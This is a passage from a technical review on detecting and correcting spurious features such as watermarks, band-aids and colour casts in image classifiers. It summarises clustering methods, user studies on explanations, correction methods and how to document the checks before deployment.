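Five of the nine settings gave usable labels for both classes, one gave them for a single class, and three gave none. The paper's text lists symmetric Smiling among the failures, but its tables contain results for that version and none for the asymmetric one, so the text seems to name the wrong version. The Follicles group sizes in the results also differ from those in the paper's dataset description, so that row is less certain.

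SpRAy did not always separate a feature that the network relied on heavily. The network for asymmetric Smiling had the lowest worst-group accuracy, 1.0%, but still gave no usable clusters. Delzer and Bender had expected watermarks to be easier because SpRAy had succeeded with the copyright tag. They point out that a horse picture either has the tag or lacks it, while every face has a watermark and only its opacity varies.

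In the asymmetric version, the healthy tissue images were split evenly between the two hospitals, so neither group was rare. But the labels were right for only about 67% of these images, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Gender was the hardest feature to find. A network has to combine many cues to recognise it, such as beards, make-up and eyebrow shape, and the worst-group accuracies suggest that the networks relied on it less than on the simplest features. SpRAy often grouped the faces by background colour instead. Delzer and Bender suspect that background colour happened to correlate with hair colour in their small sample. If so, SpRAy found a real spurious feature, but the benchmark counts this as a failure because that feature was not the planted one.

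Labelling every image correctly is also harder than noticing that something is wrong. Among the faces that are not smiling, only six of the 30 images in SpRAy's cluster had a watermark more opaque than the threshold. The cluster is therefore a poor way to label images, but 20% of its images had such a watermark, compared with 2% of the class. A reviewer might notice the difference, though the study did not test this.

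### Hand-drawn clusters and tuning

Delzer and Bender drew the clusters in the table by hand on t-SNE and UMAP maps. They also tried four automatic methods (k-means, agglomerative clustering, DBSCAN and HDBSCAN), but only DBSCAN produced usable labels, and only occasionally. They give no accuracy figures for the automatic clusters. In their example, the bright squares in the symmetric version, the hand-drawn clusters matched the true groups almost perfectly, while the automatic ones, except DBSCAN's, matched poorly.

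They suspect that the difference in group size is the cause. For k-means, the arithmetic supports this. The algorithm minimises the total squared distance to the cluster centres, and splitting a large group in two can reduce that total more than isolating a small one. For example, if 490 images form a bell-shaped group along a line, k-means with two clusters will split that group instead of isolating ten other images, unless the ten lie nearly seven standard deviations from its centre.

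Another problem is that a person drawing clusters by hand may know what to look for. Delzer and Bender varied the layer, the number of eigenvectors, the preprocessing and the settings of the maps until the groups separated well. The layer mattered most. For Squares, a middle layer separated bright and dark backgrounds better than the layer before the output, while the other datasets usually needed one of the last layers. UMAP often split the majority into several groups, which could mislead someone who does not know how many to expect. Heatmap quality was not a reliable guide to cluster quality, since clear heatmaps sometimes gave worse clusters than unclear ones.

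The researchers doubt that someone who didn't know what the feature was, or even that there was one, could have reproduced their results, so their figures are optimistic for a real search on the same data. But the data are unusually difficult, because ten images may be too few and too varied to form a recognisable pattern. A class with several hundred affected images could give better results with less tuning.

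### Explanations when the user doesn't know the feature

Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations would reveal a feature to someone who had not been looking for it. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. They tested three types of explanation:

- Heatmaps, made with four gradient-based methods.
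- TCAV, the test of sensitivity to a concept described earlier.
- Influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction.

When the researchers knew about the tag or the stripes and tested for them explicitly, all three types gave some indication of the fault. Blur was harder to detect, as heatmaps did not reliably reveal it and TCAV performed poorly even with a concept made specifically for it. When TCAV tested only medically valid concepts, such as regions of the hand, its scores did not distinguish a faulty network from a clean one.

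The researchers also measured false alarms for heatmaps. They compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marks only the tag, using a similarity index on which 1 means the images are identical. The first number in each cell is for a network that relies on the tag, and the second is for a clean network that received images with the same tag.

| Heatmap method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
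| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the heatmaps resembled the ideal one about as much when the network ignored the tag as when it relied on it. A person who saw the tag highlighted could easily have concluded that the network relied on it when it didn't. TCAV was less prone to this error.

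To imitate a user who does not know about the tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of faulty and clean networks on images without it. They conclude that the heatmaps would not reveal the fault. For every method except Guided Backpropagation, however, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak by their own rule of thumb. The heatmaps did differ, then, and the scores support the conclusion less than they seem to. But a user normally has only one network and doesn't know what a clean network's heatmap would look like, so the difference may not help.

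Their user study is more direct evidence. About 200 people, half of whom had trained a machine learning model, decided whether to recommend a dog classifier. Only some were warned about possible spurious features. The table shows each group's median rating, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation | Clean, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Clean, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
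| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, none of the explanations led people to clearly reject the faulty classifier. Heatmaps and TCAV lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, which is only the middle of the scale. With a warning, only the people who saw TCAV results rejected it. Participants in the black-border study by Achtibat and colleagues did better with CRP, but they knew which artefact to look for.

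### A classifier that reads the explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain evidence of a spurious feature that people overlook. They replaced the human user with a classifier that predicts whether an explanation came from a faulty or a clean network. For each planted feature, they trained 100 faulty and 100 clean networks on simple pictures of shapes. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each kind.

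The planted features were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole picture. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| Explanation | Flat shapes (square / stripe / noise) | 3D shapes (square / stripe / noise) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients heatmaps | 80% / 83% / 72% | 100% / 100% / 99% |
| Influential training images | 89% / 88% / 80% | 68% / 87% / 70% |
| Extracted concepts | 72% / 71% / 74% | 60% / 72% / 57% |

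On the 3D shapes, heatmaps were enough to identify the faulty network at least 98% of the time, even when the image lacked the planted feature and belonged to an unrelated class. A person would see nothing unusual in such a heatmap.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity index. In a toy task, they found that heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 against the ideal heatmap, where a perfect match scores 1. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so the index may depend heavily on how one prepares the heatmaps. The absolute values in their table are therefore hard to interpret, but this does not affect the user study.

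The reply shows that the explanations contain information about the planted feature, but not that someone could use it to find an unknown one. The classifier learned from 70 networks that all had the same planted fault, and an analyst with that many labelled examples would already know what the feature was. The two studies are compatible because a trained classifier can detect differences between explanations that someone who doesn't know about the feature would miss.

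Neither study tested clusters of atypical predictions, but there are reasons to expect them to help. According to Adebayo and colleagues, someone using heatmaps to find a feature has to look at images that contain it, with the heatmap computed for the class the feature goes with. An atypical cluster can supply these images side by side. The clusters also come from comparing predictions within one network, so the analyst does not need a clean network for reference.

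Other findings probably carry over. Someone still has to interpret the images and heatmaps, and an unexpected blur may be as hard to recognise in a cluster as in a single picture. The false alarms are another reason to test a suspected feature with the edits described earlier. PCX's false-alarm rate could be higher or lower, because it uses LRP, which was not among the four heatmap methods tested.

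### What people conclude from a group of images

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well people interpret groups of errors. They used a network that detects objects in everyday photographs, and looked for groups of images in which it missed an aeroplane, train, giraffe, pair of skis or piece of broccoli. They formed the groups with Domino, described earlier, and PlaneSpot, which clusters images on a two-dimensional map of the network's activations. For comparison, they also made groups of randomly chosen errors.

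Fifteen computer science students each saw up to 20 images from each of twelve groups and described in words where the network performed badly. To check a description such as "broccoli on pizza", the researchers collected images that matched it and measured the network's accuracy on them. They counted the description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the object in general. They could check only 136 of the 180 descriptions because they found too few matching images for the rest.

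| Source of the group | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. People were still wrong about a quarter of the time with Domino and about half the time with PlaneSpot.

Descriptions that fitted more of the images were no more likely to be correct. Those that matched at least 15 of the 20 images shown were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot groups. This is because these methods select errors. For example, if a network recognises 90% of zebras photographed with people, but a method shows the user only the other 10%, every image shown fits the description "zebras with people" and the network seems to fail on all such pictures.

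Participants also disagreed with one another. Three of them saw each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30%, they gave three different descriptions.

A search for atypical predictions can mislead in a similar way. Even if all 20 images in a cluster contain a fence, the fence may not explain why they are atypical, because hundreds of other images in the class may contain fences and have ordinary concept relevance vectors. The analyst should look for other images with the suspected feature and check whether their vectors resemble those in the cluster. Asking several reviewers to describe the cluster independently would also show how obvious the feature is.

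The error rates may not apply to atypical clusters, because the students saw only images and whether the network was right, while someone using PCX can also see which concepts are unusual and where they appear in the image. This extra information could improve the answers, or it could make a wrong answer more convincing.

### How often methods find the right group

A reviewer can only recognise a feature if the method groups the right images. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) measured this grouping step without human reviewers in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. They trained networks to detect a square in computer-generated pictures, and made the networks fail on certain combinations of features, such as a square together with a blue circle, by mislabelling the training images that contained them. They call each such combination a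 blindspot.

Each of the 100 test cases had one to three blindspots. A group counted toward finding a blindspot only if at least 80% of its images belonged to that blindspot. A method found the blindspot if those groups together covered at least 80% of the affected images. A group that did not belong to any blindspot was a false discovery. The researchers then repeated the experiment with real photographs and lowered the threshold to 50%.

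| Method | Blindspots found, generated pictures | False discoveries, generated pictures | Blindspots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

Every method found far fewer blindspots in photographs than in generated pictures, even though the test on photographs was easier to pass. The false-discovery rate on photographs is unknown, because a group that looks like a false discovery may reveal a real fault that nobody planted. The low false-discovery rates on generated pictures exclude cases in which a method found no blindspots.

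Each blindspot was harder to find when a network had several, partly because the methods merged them into one group. Most methods also did worse on rarer and more specific combinations. Two settings of the Spotlight method performed almost equally on average but found different blindspots, so there may be no single best setting for a network with several faults. Someone searching for an unknown fault also has no known answer to tune the method against.

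Plumb and colleagues also inspected two-dimensional maps of several well-known datasets by eye. They could see some faults known from earlier research, but often as small or oddly shaped clusters that a standard algorithm would probably miss. This agrees with Delzer and Bender's finding that people draw better clusters than algorithms do.

These rates are for groups of errors, and the wrong labels guaranteed that there would be errors to group. The rates don't measure how well the check finds a planted watermark that helps the network give correct answers. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether blindspots made with wrong labels resemble natural ones.

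### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Later work has improved how methods form and describe groups, but has done less to test how well people interpret them. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses datasets with known errors, such as birds on the wrong background, and checks whether the keywords attached to each group explain why the network fails. It recovered the known groups better than earlier methods, but it works only with networks that first predict a set of named concepts and then use those concepts to choose the class.

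*GH-ESD* (2025) addresses consistent but misleading groups by scoring how strongly each object fits a proposed description and accepting the description only if errors become more common as the fit improves. Analysts could adapt this test to atypical clusters by checking whether the class score rises steadily as a suspected watermark becomes more visible.

By contrast, *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) presents random samples from its groups to show that the images in each group have something in common. The results of Johnson and colleagues suggest that such samples are weak evidence that a description of the group is correct.

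Yan and colleagues asked experts to use their tool on a car detector. All the experts recognised that the errors in one group mainly occurred at an airport. One expert wondered whether snow caused errors, searched for snowy scenes, and adjusted the selection to include five false alarms and eight missed cars. The reported precision and recall imply that the selection contained only three correct detections. The expert chose the cut-off while looking at the errors, so the true error rate in snow could be much lower than these counts suggest. The example illustrates how people use such a tool but doesn't measure how often their conclusions are right.

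Automated searches still need a reviewer. In *SPELUNKA*, Parent and colleagues (2026) used language models to find features that appear too often in the top results of an image search. They recovered the water and forest backgrounds in the bird dataset, but they caution that the method does not judge whether an association is harmful.

### Error rates that remain unmeasured

None of these studies measured how often reviewers who examine clusters of atypical predictions miss an unknown spurious feature or report one in a clean network. They also did not measure how often reviewers agree about the same cluster, or how often a language model's assessment of a cluster matches the result of editing the images.

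Misses at each step of the check compound. If a method isolated 70% of spurious features in a cluster, and reviewers recognised 70% of those, the check would find only 49% overall, even if every later test were perfect. Multiplying the available rates would not give a reliable overall figure, because they come from different methods, datasets and definitions of success.

Researchers could measure the check's miss and false alarm rates directly with the design of the user study by Adebayo and colleagues. They could train some networks with a planted feature and others without one, then show reviewers the atypical clusters from each without saying which networks are faulty. The faulty networks would give the miss rate, and the clean ones would give the false alarm rate. The planted features should include some that affect most of a class and some with no clear location, such as blur, because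 testing only small, visible tags would make the check look more reliable than it is.

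## Finding all affected images and correcting the model

A confirmed cluster usually contains only some of the images with the spurious feature. In the earlier band-aid example, a strict threshold selected 13 images from a class in which 52 had a band-aid. The analyst needs to find the remaining affected images to measure the feature's effect on the model and correct it, so Pahde and colleagues use the cluster to build a detector for the feature.

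### Turning the cluster into a detector

The analyst labels the images in the cluster as affected and the others as clean, then fits a CAV, here written $h$, to the two sets, as in the TCAV test. The *bias score* of an image $x$ is the projection of its activations $a(x)$ onto the CAV:

$$s(x) = h^\top a(x)$$

Some of the initial labels are wrong because affected images outside the cluster are labeled clean. The analyst therefore ranks the supposedly clean images by score, inspects those at the top, corrects any wrong labels and fits the CAV again. The analyst repeats these steps until an inspection changes no labels.

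Delzer and Bender advise taking the affected and clean training images from the same class. If the affected images were all ordinary moles and the clean ones included melanomas, the CAV would partly represent the difference between moles and melanomas.

Pahde and colleagues used such scores in their comparison of layers, described earlier. The table gives the average precision for VGG-16 on unseen images. Average precision is 1 when every affected image ranks above every clean one, and roughly equals the share of affected images when the ranking is random. The first number in each cell is for the CAV and the second is for the best single unit in the layer.

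| Artefact | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band-aid | 0.99 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.31 | 1.00 / 0.29 | 0.98 / 0.32 |
| Ruler | 0.85 / 0.31 | 0.92 / 0.40 | 0.93 / 0.68 | 0.88 / 0.56 |
| Microscope circle | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.86 / 0.83 | 0.86 / 0.88 | 0.84 / 0.78 |
| Timestamp | 0.85 / 0.29 | 0.63 / 0.63 | 0.74 / 0.52 | 0.43 / 0.83 |
| Pacemaker | 0.16 / 0.08 | 0.62 / 0.25 | 0.87 / 0.52 | 0.82 / 0.41 |
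| Brightness | 0.97 / 0.04 | 0.98 / 0.04 | 1.00 / 0.12 | 1.00 / 0.47 |

The layer matters most for pacemakers, where average precision rises from 0.16 in layer 4 to 0.87 in layer 10. For the timestamp, the CAV works best in layer 4. To choose a layer, one can hold back some of the confirmed images and check which layer's CAV ranks them highest.

The CAVs' advantage over single units is clearest for brightness, which probably affects many units slightly. For the timestamp in layer 13, the best unit does better than the CAV. These CAVs were fitted using existing labels, so a CAV fitted to a handful of images from a first cluster will probably do worse.

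The AUROC, a common alternative to average precision, is the probability that a random affected image scores higher than a random clean one. It can be high even when the ranking is of little practical use. The timestamp CAV in layer 13 has an AUROC of 0.98 but an average precision of only 0.43. With 100 affected images among 10,000 clean ones, an AUROC of 0.98 means that on average 200 clean images rank above an affected one.

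The ranking also exposed mistakes in the existing labels. Pahde and colleagues found rulers, a pacemaker and barely visible skin-marker ink among the highest-scoring images labelled as clean. If a feature is spurious for some classes but valid for others, they suggest computing the score from relevances instead of activations, since relevances depend on the class.

### Measuring the damage

With the labels, the analyst can compute accuracy for each combination of class and artefact, unless a combination has no images. In ISIC 2019, for example, the labelled band-aids occur only beside ordinary moles, so there are no melanomas with band-aids to test.

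The alternative is to compare accuracy on a clean test set with accuracy on a copy that has the artefact added to every image, whatever its class. The clean set shows whether the model can classify images without the artefact, and the copy shows whether the artefact misleads it. When Pahde and colleagues added the microscope circle to every skin lesion image, the accuracy of a VGG-16 trained with the planted circle fell from 85% to 25%, and the share of non-melanoma lesions it classified as melanoma rose from 4% to 88%. Brightening every chest radiograph lowered a vision transformer's accuracy from 80% to 25%, and the model then classified 97% of patients without an enlarged heart as having one.

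Ordinary validation accuracy is a poor guide to whether a correction has worked. Anders and colleagues point out in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that a successful correction can lower accuracy, because the artefact was helping the model classify images that contained it.

Some artefacts are hard to paste into a picture, so Anders and colleagues sometimes added the CAV to the activations instead. This tests only whether the model ignores the CAV's direction. If the CAV represents the artefact poorly, the model can pass the test and still depend on the artefact.

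### What each correction changes

The simplest correction is to delete the affected images and retrain. This also discards whatever else the images could have taught the model, which is costly when data are scarce. Other methods keep the images:

| Method | What it changes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) | Training data | An image generator, and a teacher to judge edited images |
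| Augmentative Class Artifact Compensation (A-ClArC) | Training images or their activations | A copy of the artefact, or a CAV |
| Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) | Training loss | Masks showing where the artefact is |
| Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) | Training loss | A CAV |
| Group DRO | Training loss | Class and artefact labels for all images |
| Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) | Activations | A CAV |
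| Reactive P-ClArC | Activations of selected images | A CAV and a rule for selecting images |
| Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) | Last layer | A small set with equal numbers from each group |

CFKD edits each image just enough to change the model's prediction. Suppose the model switches from "not smiling" to "smiling" when the edit only makes a watermark more opaque. The teacher, ideally a human expert, sees that the person is still not smiling, so CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with the label "not smiling". These images add examples to the rare groups. CFKD discards edits that change the person's expression, then fine-tunes the model on the enlarged dataset.

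A-ClArC adds the artefact to images from every class, so that it no longer indicates any one of them. Anders and colleagues pasted the Chinese watermark from the "carton" class into ImageNet images and fine-tuned a VGG-16 on them. On watermarked validation images, this network was clearly more accurate than one fine-tuned without the added watermarks. The same method hardly helped with the garbage truck watermark, which had little effect on either network.

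RRR penalises the model when its output responds to changes in the masked pixels. RR-ClArC penalises the squared sensitivity to the CAV, and the analyst can restrict the penalty to certain classes. Group DRO gives more weight to groups with high losses. DFR assumes that the network has already learned the valid features and that only the last layer gives them too little weight.

P-ClArC inserts a step into the network that gives every image the same bias score as the average clean image. If $h$ has length one and $z$ is the average activation of the clean images, the new activations are

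$$a' = a - (h^\top a - h^\top z)\, h$$

This needs no retraining, but it works properly only if valid features do not vary along $h$. The reactive form makes the change only under certain conditions, such as when the bias score indicates that the artefact is present.

The best CAV for finding images is not necessarily the best one for correcting the model. Suppose an artefact adds 1 to unit A, while lighting adds the same varying amount to units A and B. A linear classifier detects the artefact best by subtracting B from A, which cancels the lighting, so its direction is (1, −1). But the artefact itself acts along (1, 0). Removing the classifier's direction would leave half of the artefact in A and put the other half into B. For corrections, Pahde and colleagues therefore recommend a *pattern CAV*, computed from the covariance between the activations and the artefact labels $t$:

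$$h_{\text{pattern}} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a, t)}{\mathrm{var}(t)}$$

In the example, this gives (1, 0).

### Results with true labels and with SpRAy labels

Delzer and Bender applied five corrections to the networks from their nine settings. They measured *average group accuracy*, the mean of the four groups' accuracies, which weights rare and common groups equally. They ran the methods that need group labels once with the true labels and, where SpRAy had produced usable labels, again with those. The table gives all values as percentages, with results for SpRAy labels after the slash.

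| Setting | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 52.1 / 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 73.9 / 68.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 57.5 / 54.0 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
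| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Tissue, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.8 / 77.5 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 |

CFKD, which needs no group labels, performed best in six of the nine settings. On symmetric Squares, it raised average group accuracy from 51.1% to 94.5% and worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 88.3%. It failed on the asymmetric tissue data, where the average stayed the same and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The edited tissue images looked plausible to the researchers, and they could not find the cause of the failure. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy in that setting to 75.6%.

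Unlike the other methods, CFKD had help from a network trained on data with equal numbers of images from every group, which acted as the teacher in place of a human expert. CFKD also made four edits per image, so a human teacher would have had to judge about 4,000 edited images for a dataset of 1,000. DFR was at a disadvantage because its inventors recommend using images that the network has not seen. Here it usually had 32 training images, and the network already classified most or all of them correctly, so there was little left to learn from them.

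Correction generally helped less with SpRAy labels than with true labels. Over the five settings with both kinds of label, the uncorrected networks averaged 63.7%. RR-ClArC averaged 79.1% with true labels and 75.8% with SpRAy labels, and P-ClArC averaged 77.6% and 74.3%. These averages exclude the settings where SpRAy failed, and people who knew the planted feature drew the clusters by hand.

Some methods sometimes did better with SpRAy labels than with true ones, which suggests that chance played a large part. The researchers chose among many versions of each corrected network by average group accuracy on the validation images. Except in Follicles, each rare group had only two validation images, so a single one of them changed the average by 12.5 points. On symmetric Smiling, RR-ClArC with SpRAy labels produced a version about as good as the best one with true labels, but mislabelled validation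 images led the researchers to select a worse one. An analyst who finds more affected images should therefore reserve some for validation instead of using them all for training.

### Harm to valid features

A correction can also damage features that the model needs. The next table shows results from Pahde and colleagues for the microscope circle in skin lesion images. Each cell gives accuracy on the clean test set, then accuracy with the circle inserted into every image.

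| Correction | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% / 25% | 87% / 28% | 81% / 27% |
| RRR | 82% / 73% | 84% / 51% | 77% / 59% |
| RR-ClArC | 82% / 64% | 86% / 76% | 81% / 31% |
| P-ClArC | 42% / 58% | 82% / 59% | 81% / 30% |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 84% / 59% | 87% / 60% | 81% / 30% |

P-ClArC cut the VGG-16's accuracy on clean images from 85% to 42%, because the direction for the circle, which it removed from every image, also carried information about the lesion. Pahde and colleagues call this collateral damage. The reactive form kept clean accuracy at 84% and matched P-ClArC on images with the circle. Accuracy on those images stayed well below 84% with both forms, perhaps because neither lets the network learn a better way of deciding.

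RRR worked best on the VGG-16 and RR-ClArC on the ResNet-50. The RRR results in the table use exact masks, but masks computed from heatmaps worked about as well on the VGG-16, reaching 70% to 73% with the circle inserted. This is encouraging because the computed masks covered little more than the circle's edge.

The transformer was much harder to correct. RR-ClArC reduced its measured sensitivity to the CAV to zero for all three planted artefacts, but accuracy rose only from 27% to 31% with the circle inserted and stayed at 42% with the timestamp. The sensitivity score covered only the direction penalised in training, so it could not detect reliance on the artefact through other directions. Testing with inserted artefacts is therefore better evidence that a correction has worked.

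Loss penalties also require tuning, because a penalty that is too weak has no effect and one that is too strong suppresses valid features. The best strength for RR-ClArC ranged from 10 to 5 trillion across the datasets and networks, so a setting that worked for one model is little help in choosing one for another.

### Repeating the cluster analysis

Removing one spurious feature can increase the influence of another. Suppose a watermark contributes 6 to a class score, the object 3 and a grey border 1. The border accounts for 10% of the score. If a correction removes only the watermark's contribution, the border's share rises to 25%, and fine-tuning could raise it further if the border also helps to predict the label.

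Correcting a model's reliance on one spurious feature can make it rely more on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) calls this the "Whac-a-Mole" effect, a name from research published in 2023. Real datasets contain several spurious features, and any set of edits covers only some of them. According to the 2026 paper, researchers still lack a theory of when correcting one feature has this effect.

The tests above might not reveal such a change, because they measure only the feature the analyst already knows about. In the tissue data, SpRAy had found a black bar that appeared only in healthy samples. A network corrected for the hospitals' colours could still use the bar, but Delzer and Bender lacked the labels to measure this. They leave open how well the corrections work when several spurious features interact.

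The old clusters cannot show whether the corrected model has switched to another spurious feature, because they describe how the uncorrected model decided. After a correction, the analyst has to compute new concept relevance vectors, fit new prototypes and inspect the new clusters. The inspection should cover the most relevant concepts of typical predictions, in case the replacement feature is common, and classes that looked sound before, since they share the network's layers with the corrected class. If fine-tuning has changed the layer that supplied the CAV, or any earlier layer, the analyst must also refit the CAV.

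Pahde and colleagues build this repetition into their procedure, which cycles through finding a spurious feature, modelling it, correcting the model and evaluating the result. It is hard to know when to stop because no accuracy figure covers features that nobody has identified. CFKD offers a partial check called *feedback accuracy*, the share of edits that the teacher accepts as a real change of class. If a corrected model no longer relies on a watermark but now relies on the background colour, edits to the background alone can change its prediction. The teacher will reject these edits, which lowers the score even if nobody has labelled the backgrounds.

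The analyst should also keep the test sets with inserted artefacts from earlier rounds and retest the model on them in each new round, since correcting the model for a second artefact could restore its reliance on the first.

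## Using the check before deployment

After the analysts correct and retest a model, someone has to decide whether to deploy it. That person may not have taken part in the search and relies on the *validation file*, the documents that describe how the developers tested the model and what they found. For a skin lesion classifier, the check could add an entry stating that band-aids raise the score for ordinary moles. The entry would list the images that show a band-aid and give the share of melanomas that the model classifies as benign when someone pastes a band-aid into the image.

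An entry like this leaves several options besides rejecting the model. The developers can try another correction, the clinic can remove band-aids before photographing the skin, or the software can refuse pictures that contain a band-aid. An overall accuracy of 92% would not help anyone choose among these options, because it does not show which pictures cause the errors.

The check cannot prove that no spurious feature remains. Suppose that 500 out of 1,000 classifiers each rely on one spurious feature, and that the check finds 49% of these features, as in the earlier invented example, with no false alarms. It would flag 245 classifiers and pass 755, but 255 of those that passed, about a third, would still rely on a spurious feature. Nobody knows the real rates, so the file should state what the analysts searched and what they found, without calling the model free of spurious features.

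### What a reviewer should ask to see

A reviewer who reads "no spurious features found" can't tell whether someone searched thoroughly or only glanced at one cluster. The table shows what the reviewer needs to know about each class, using invented entries that continue the earlier band-aid example.

| Item | Example entry | Question for the analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Model and data | Version 3; 1,300 training images of ordinary moles from two clinics; 400 images from the clinic that will use the model | Is this the version you plan to deploy? |
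| Layers | One middle layer and the last convolutional layer | Could an earlier layer reveal a colour cast? |
| Number of prototypes | One, then eight | Did a suspicious group get its own prototype? |
| Threshold | Lowest 5% by likelihood, or 65 images | How many affected images might lie above it? |
| Clusters examined | Two clusters of 20 and 14 images, 31 isolated images, and all eight prototypes | Did anyone look at the typical predictions? |
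| Verdicts | Band-aid: spurious. Pen marks: undecided. Two named dermatologists, working separately | Did they agree before they discussed it? |
| Damage | Accuracy on clean images and on copies with a band-aid, before and after correction | Did the correction harm valid features? |

A reviewer can check some of these entries against one another. For example, the images in the two clusters and the isolated images add up to the 65 that were flagged, so the analysts accounted for all of them.

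The record should include settings that the analysts tried and abandoned. An analyst who redraws a map twenty times might keep the one version without a suspicious group, and a reviewer who sees only that version would not know about the others. The record should also list the classes that nobody examined, which would be 950 of a classifier's 1,000 classes if the analysts carefully searched only 50.

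The record should name the reviewers who gave each verdict, because the verdicts depend on their knowledge of the subject. Software may have written some of the descriptions. In the tool by Yan and colleagues, for example, a language model questions a second model about each mistaken detection, then summarises the answers into an explanation of the whole group, which experts can edit. If a team uses such a tool, the record should keep the generated text separate from the expert's conclusion.

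### How many images the search needs

A cluster can form only if the data contain enough affected images. If a share $p$ of a class has the artefact, the number $X$ of affected images among $n$ independently chosen ones follows a binomial distribution. The chance of at least ten is

$$P(X \ge 10) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{9} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

For an artefact in 1% of the class, this gives:

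| Images in the class | Affected images on average | Chance of at least ten |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 500 | 5 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 54% |
| 1,300 | 13 | 84% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 99.5% |

An analyst needs about 1,570 images for a 95% chance of including at least ten affected ones. Ten is a low target, since SpRAy often failed to separate groups of that size in Delzer and Bender's experiments. A search for outliers also misses some affected images. If the threshold flags only half of them, the analyst needs about 3,140 images for a 95% chance of flagging at least ten.

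Images are often not independent. Clinics may photograph the same lesion several times, so one patient with a band-aid can account for five pictures. A set of 500 images from 100 patients is therefore less likely to include a rare artefact than a set of 500 images from 500 patients.

Measuring the damage also requires affected images, which should not come from the training data. If a model correctly classifies all ten test images that show a band-aid, its true error rate on such images could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Pasting band-aids into clean images provides a larger test set, although the pasted copies may vary less than real band-aids.

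### Why data from the site of use matters

More images from the same source may not help, because a hospital's colour cast looks typical if every training picture of a disease has it. Pictures from the hospital that plans to use the model show the same disease with a different cast. They may also contain artefacts that the training data lack, such as another type of ruler.

The analyst can do part of this comparison without diagnoses by running the finished model on the site's images, computing the concept relevance vectors, and counting how many fall below the likelihood threshold. If the threshold flags 1% of held-out images from the original source but 12% (48 of 400) from the new site, the model is making unusual predictions much more often there, and the analyst should cluster and inspect those 48 images. The cause may be harmless, such as a form of the disease that is more common among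 the new site's patients.

The analyst can also compare the share of predictions that belong to each prototype in the training data and at the new site. If a prototype for blurry pictures covers 11% of the training predictions but 40% of those at the new site, the site's camera may be the problem. Similarly, Dreyer and colleagues suggest that tracking prototypes during training could help detect data drift, a change in the data over time.

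Measuring accuracy at the new site still requires correct labels for its images. A likelihood in the normal range means only that the model is making predictions in its usual way, which may be wrong at the new site.

### Flagging unusual predictions in service

The likelihood can also be useful after deployment. *Prototypical Concept-based Explanations*, a page by Fraunhofer HHI, the institute that developed PCX, describes how the method can measure the typicality of single predictions while the model is in use. If the log-likelihood of a new prediction falls below the threshold, the software can send the image to a person, along with the concepts the model overused or underused. Otherwise, it can show the reviewers' conclusions about the nearest prototype.

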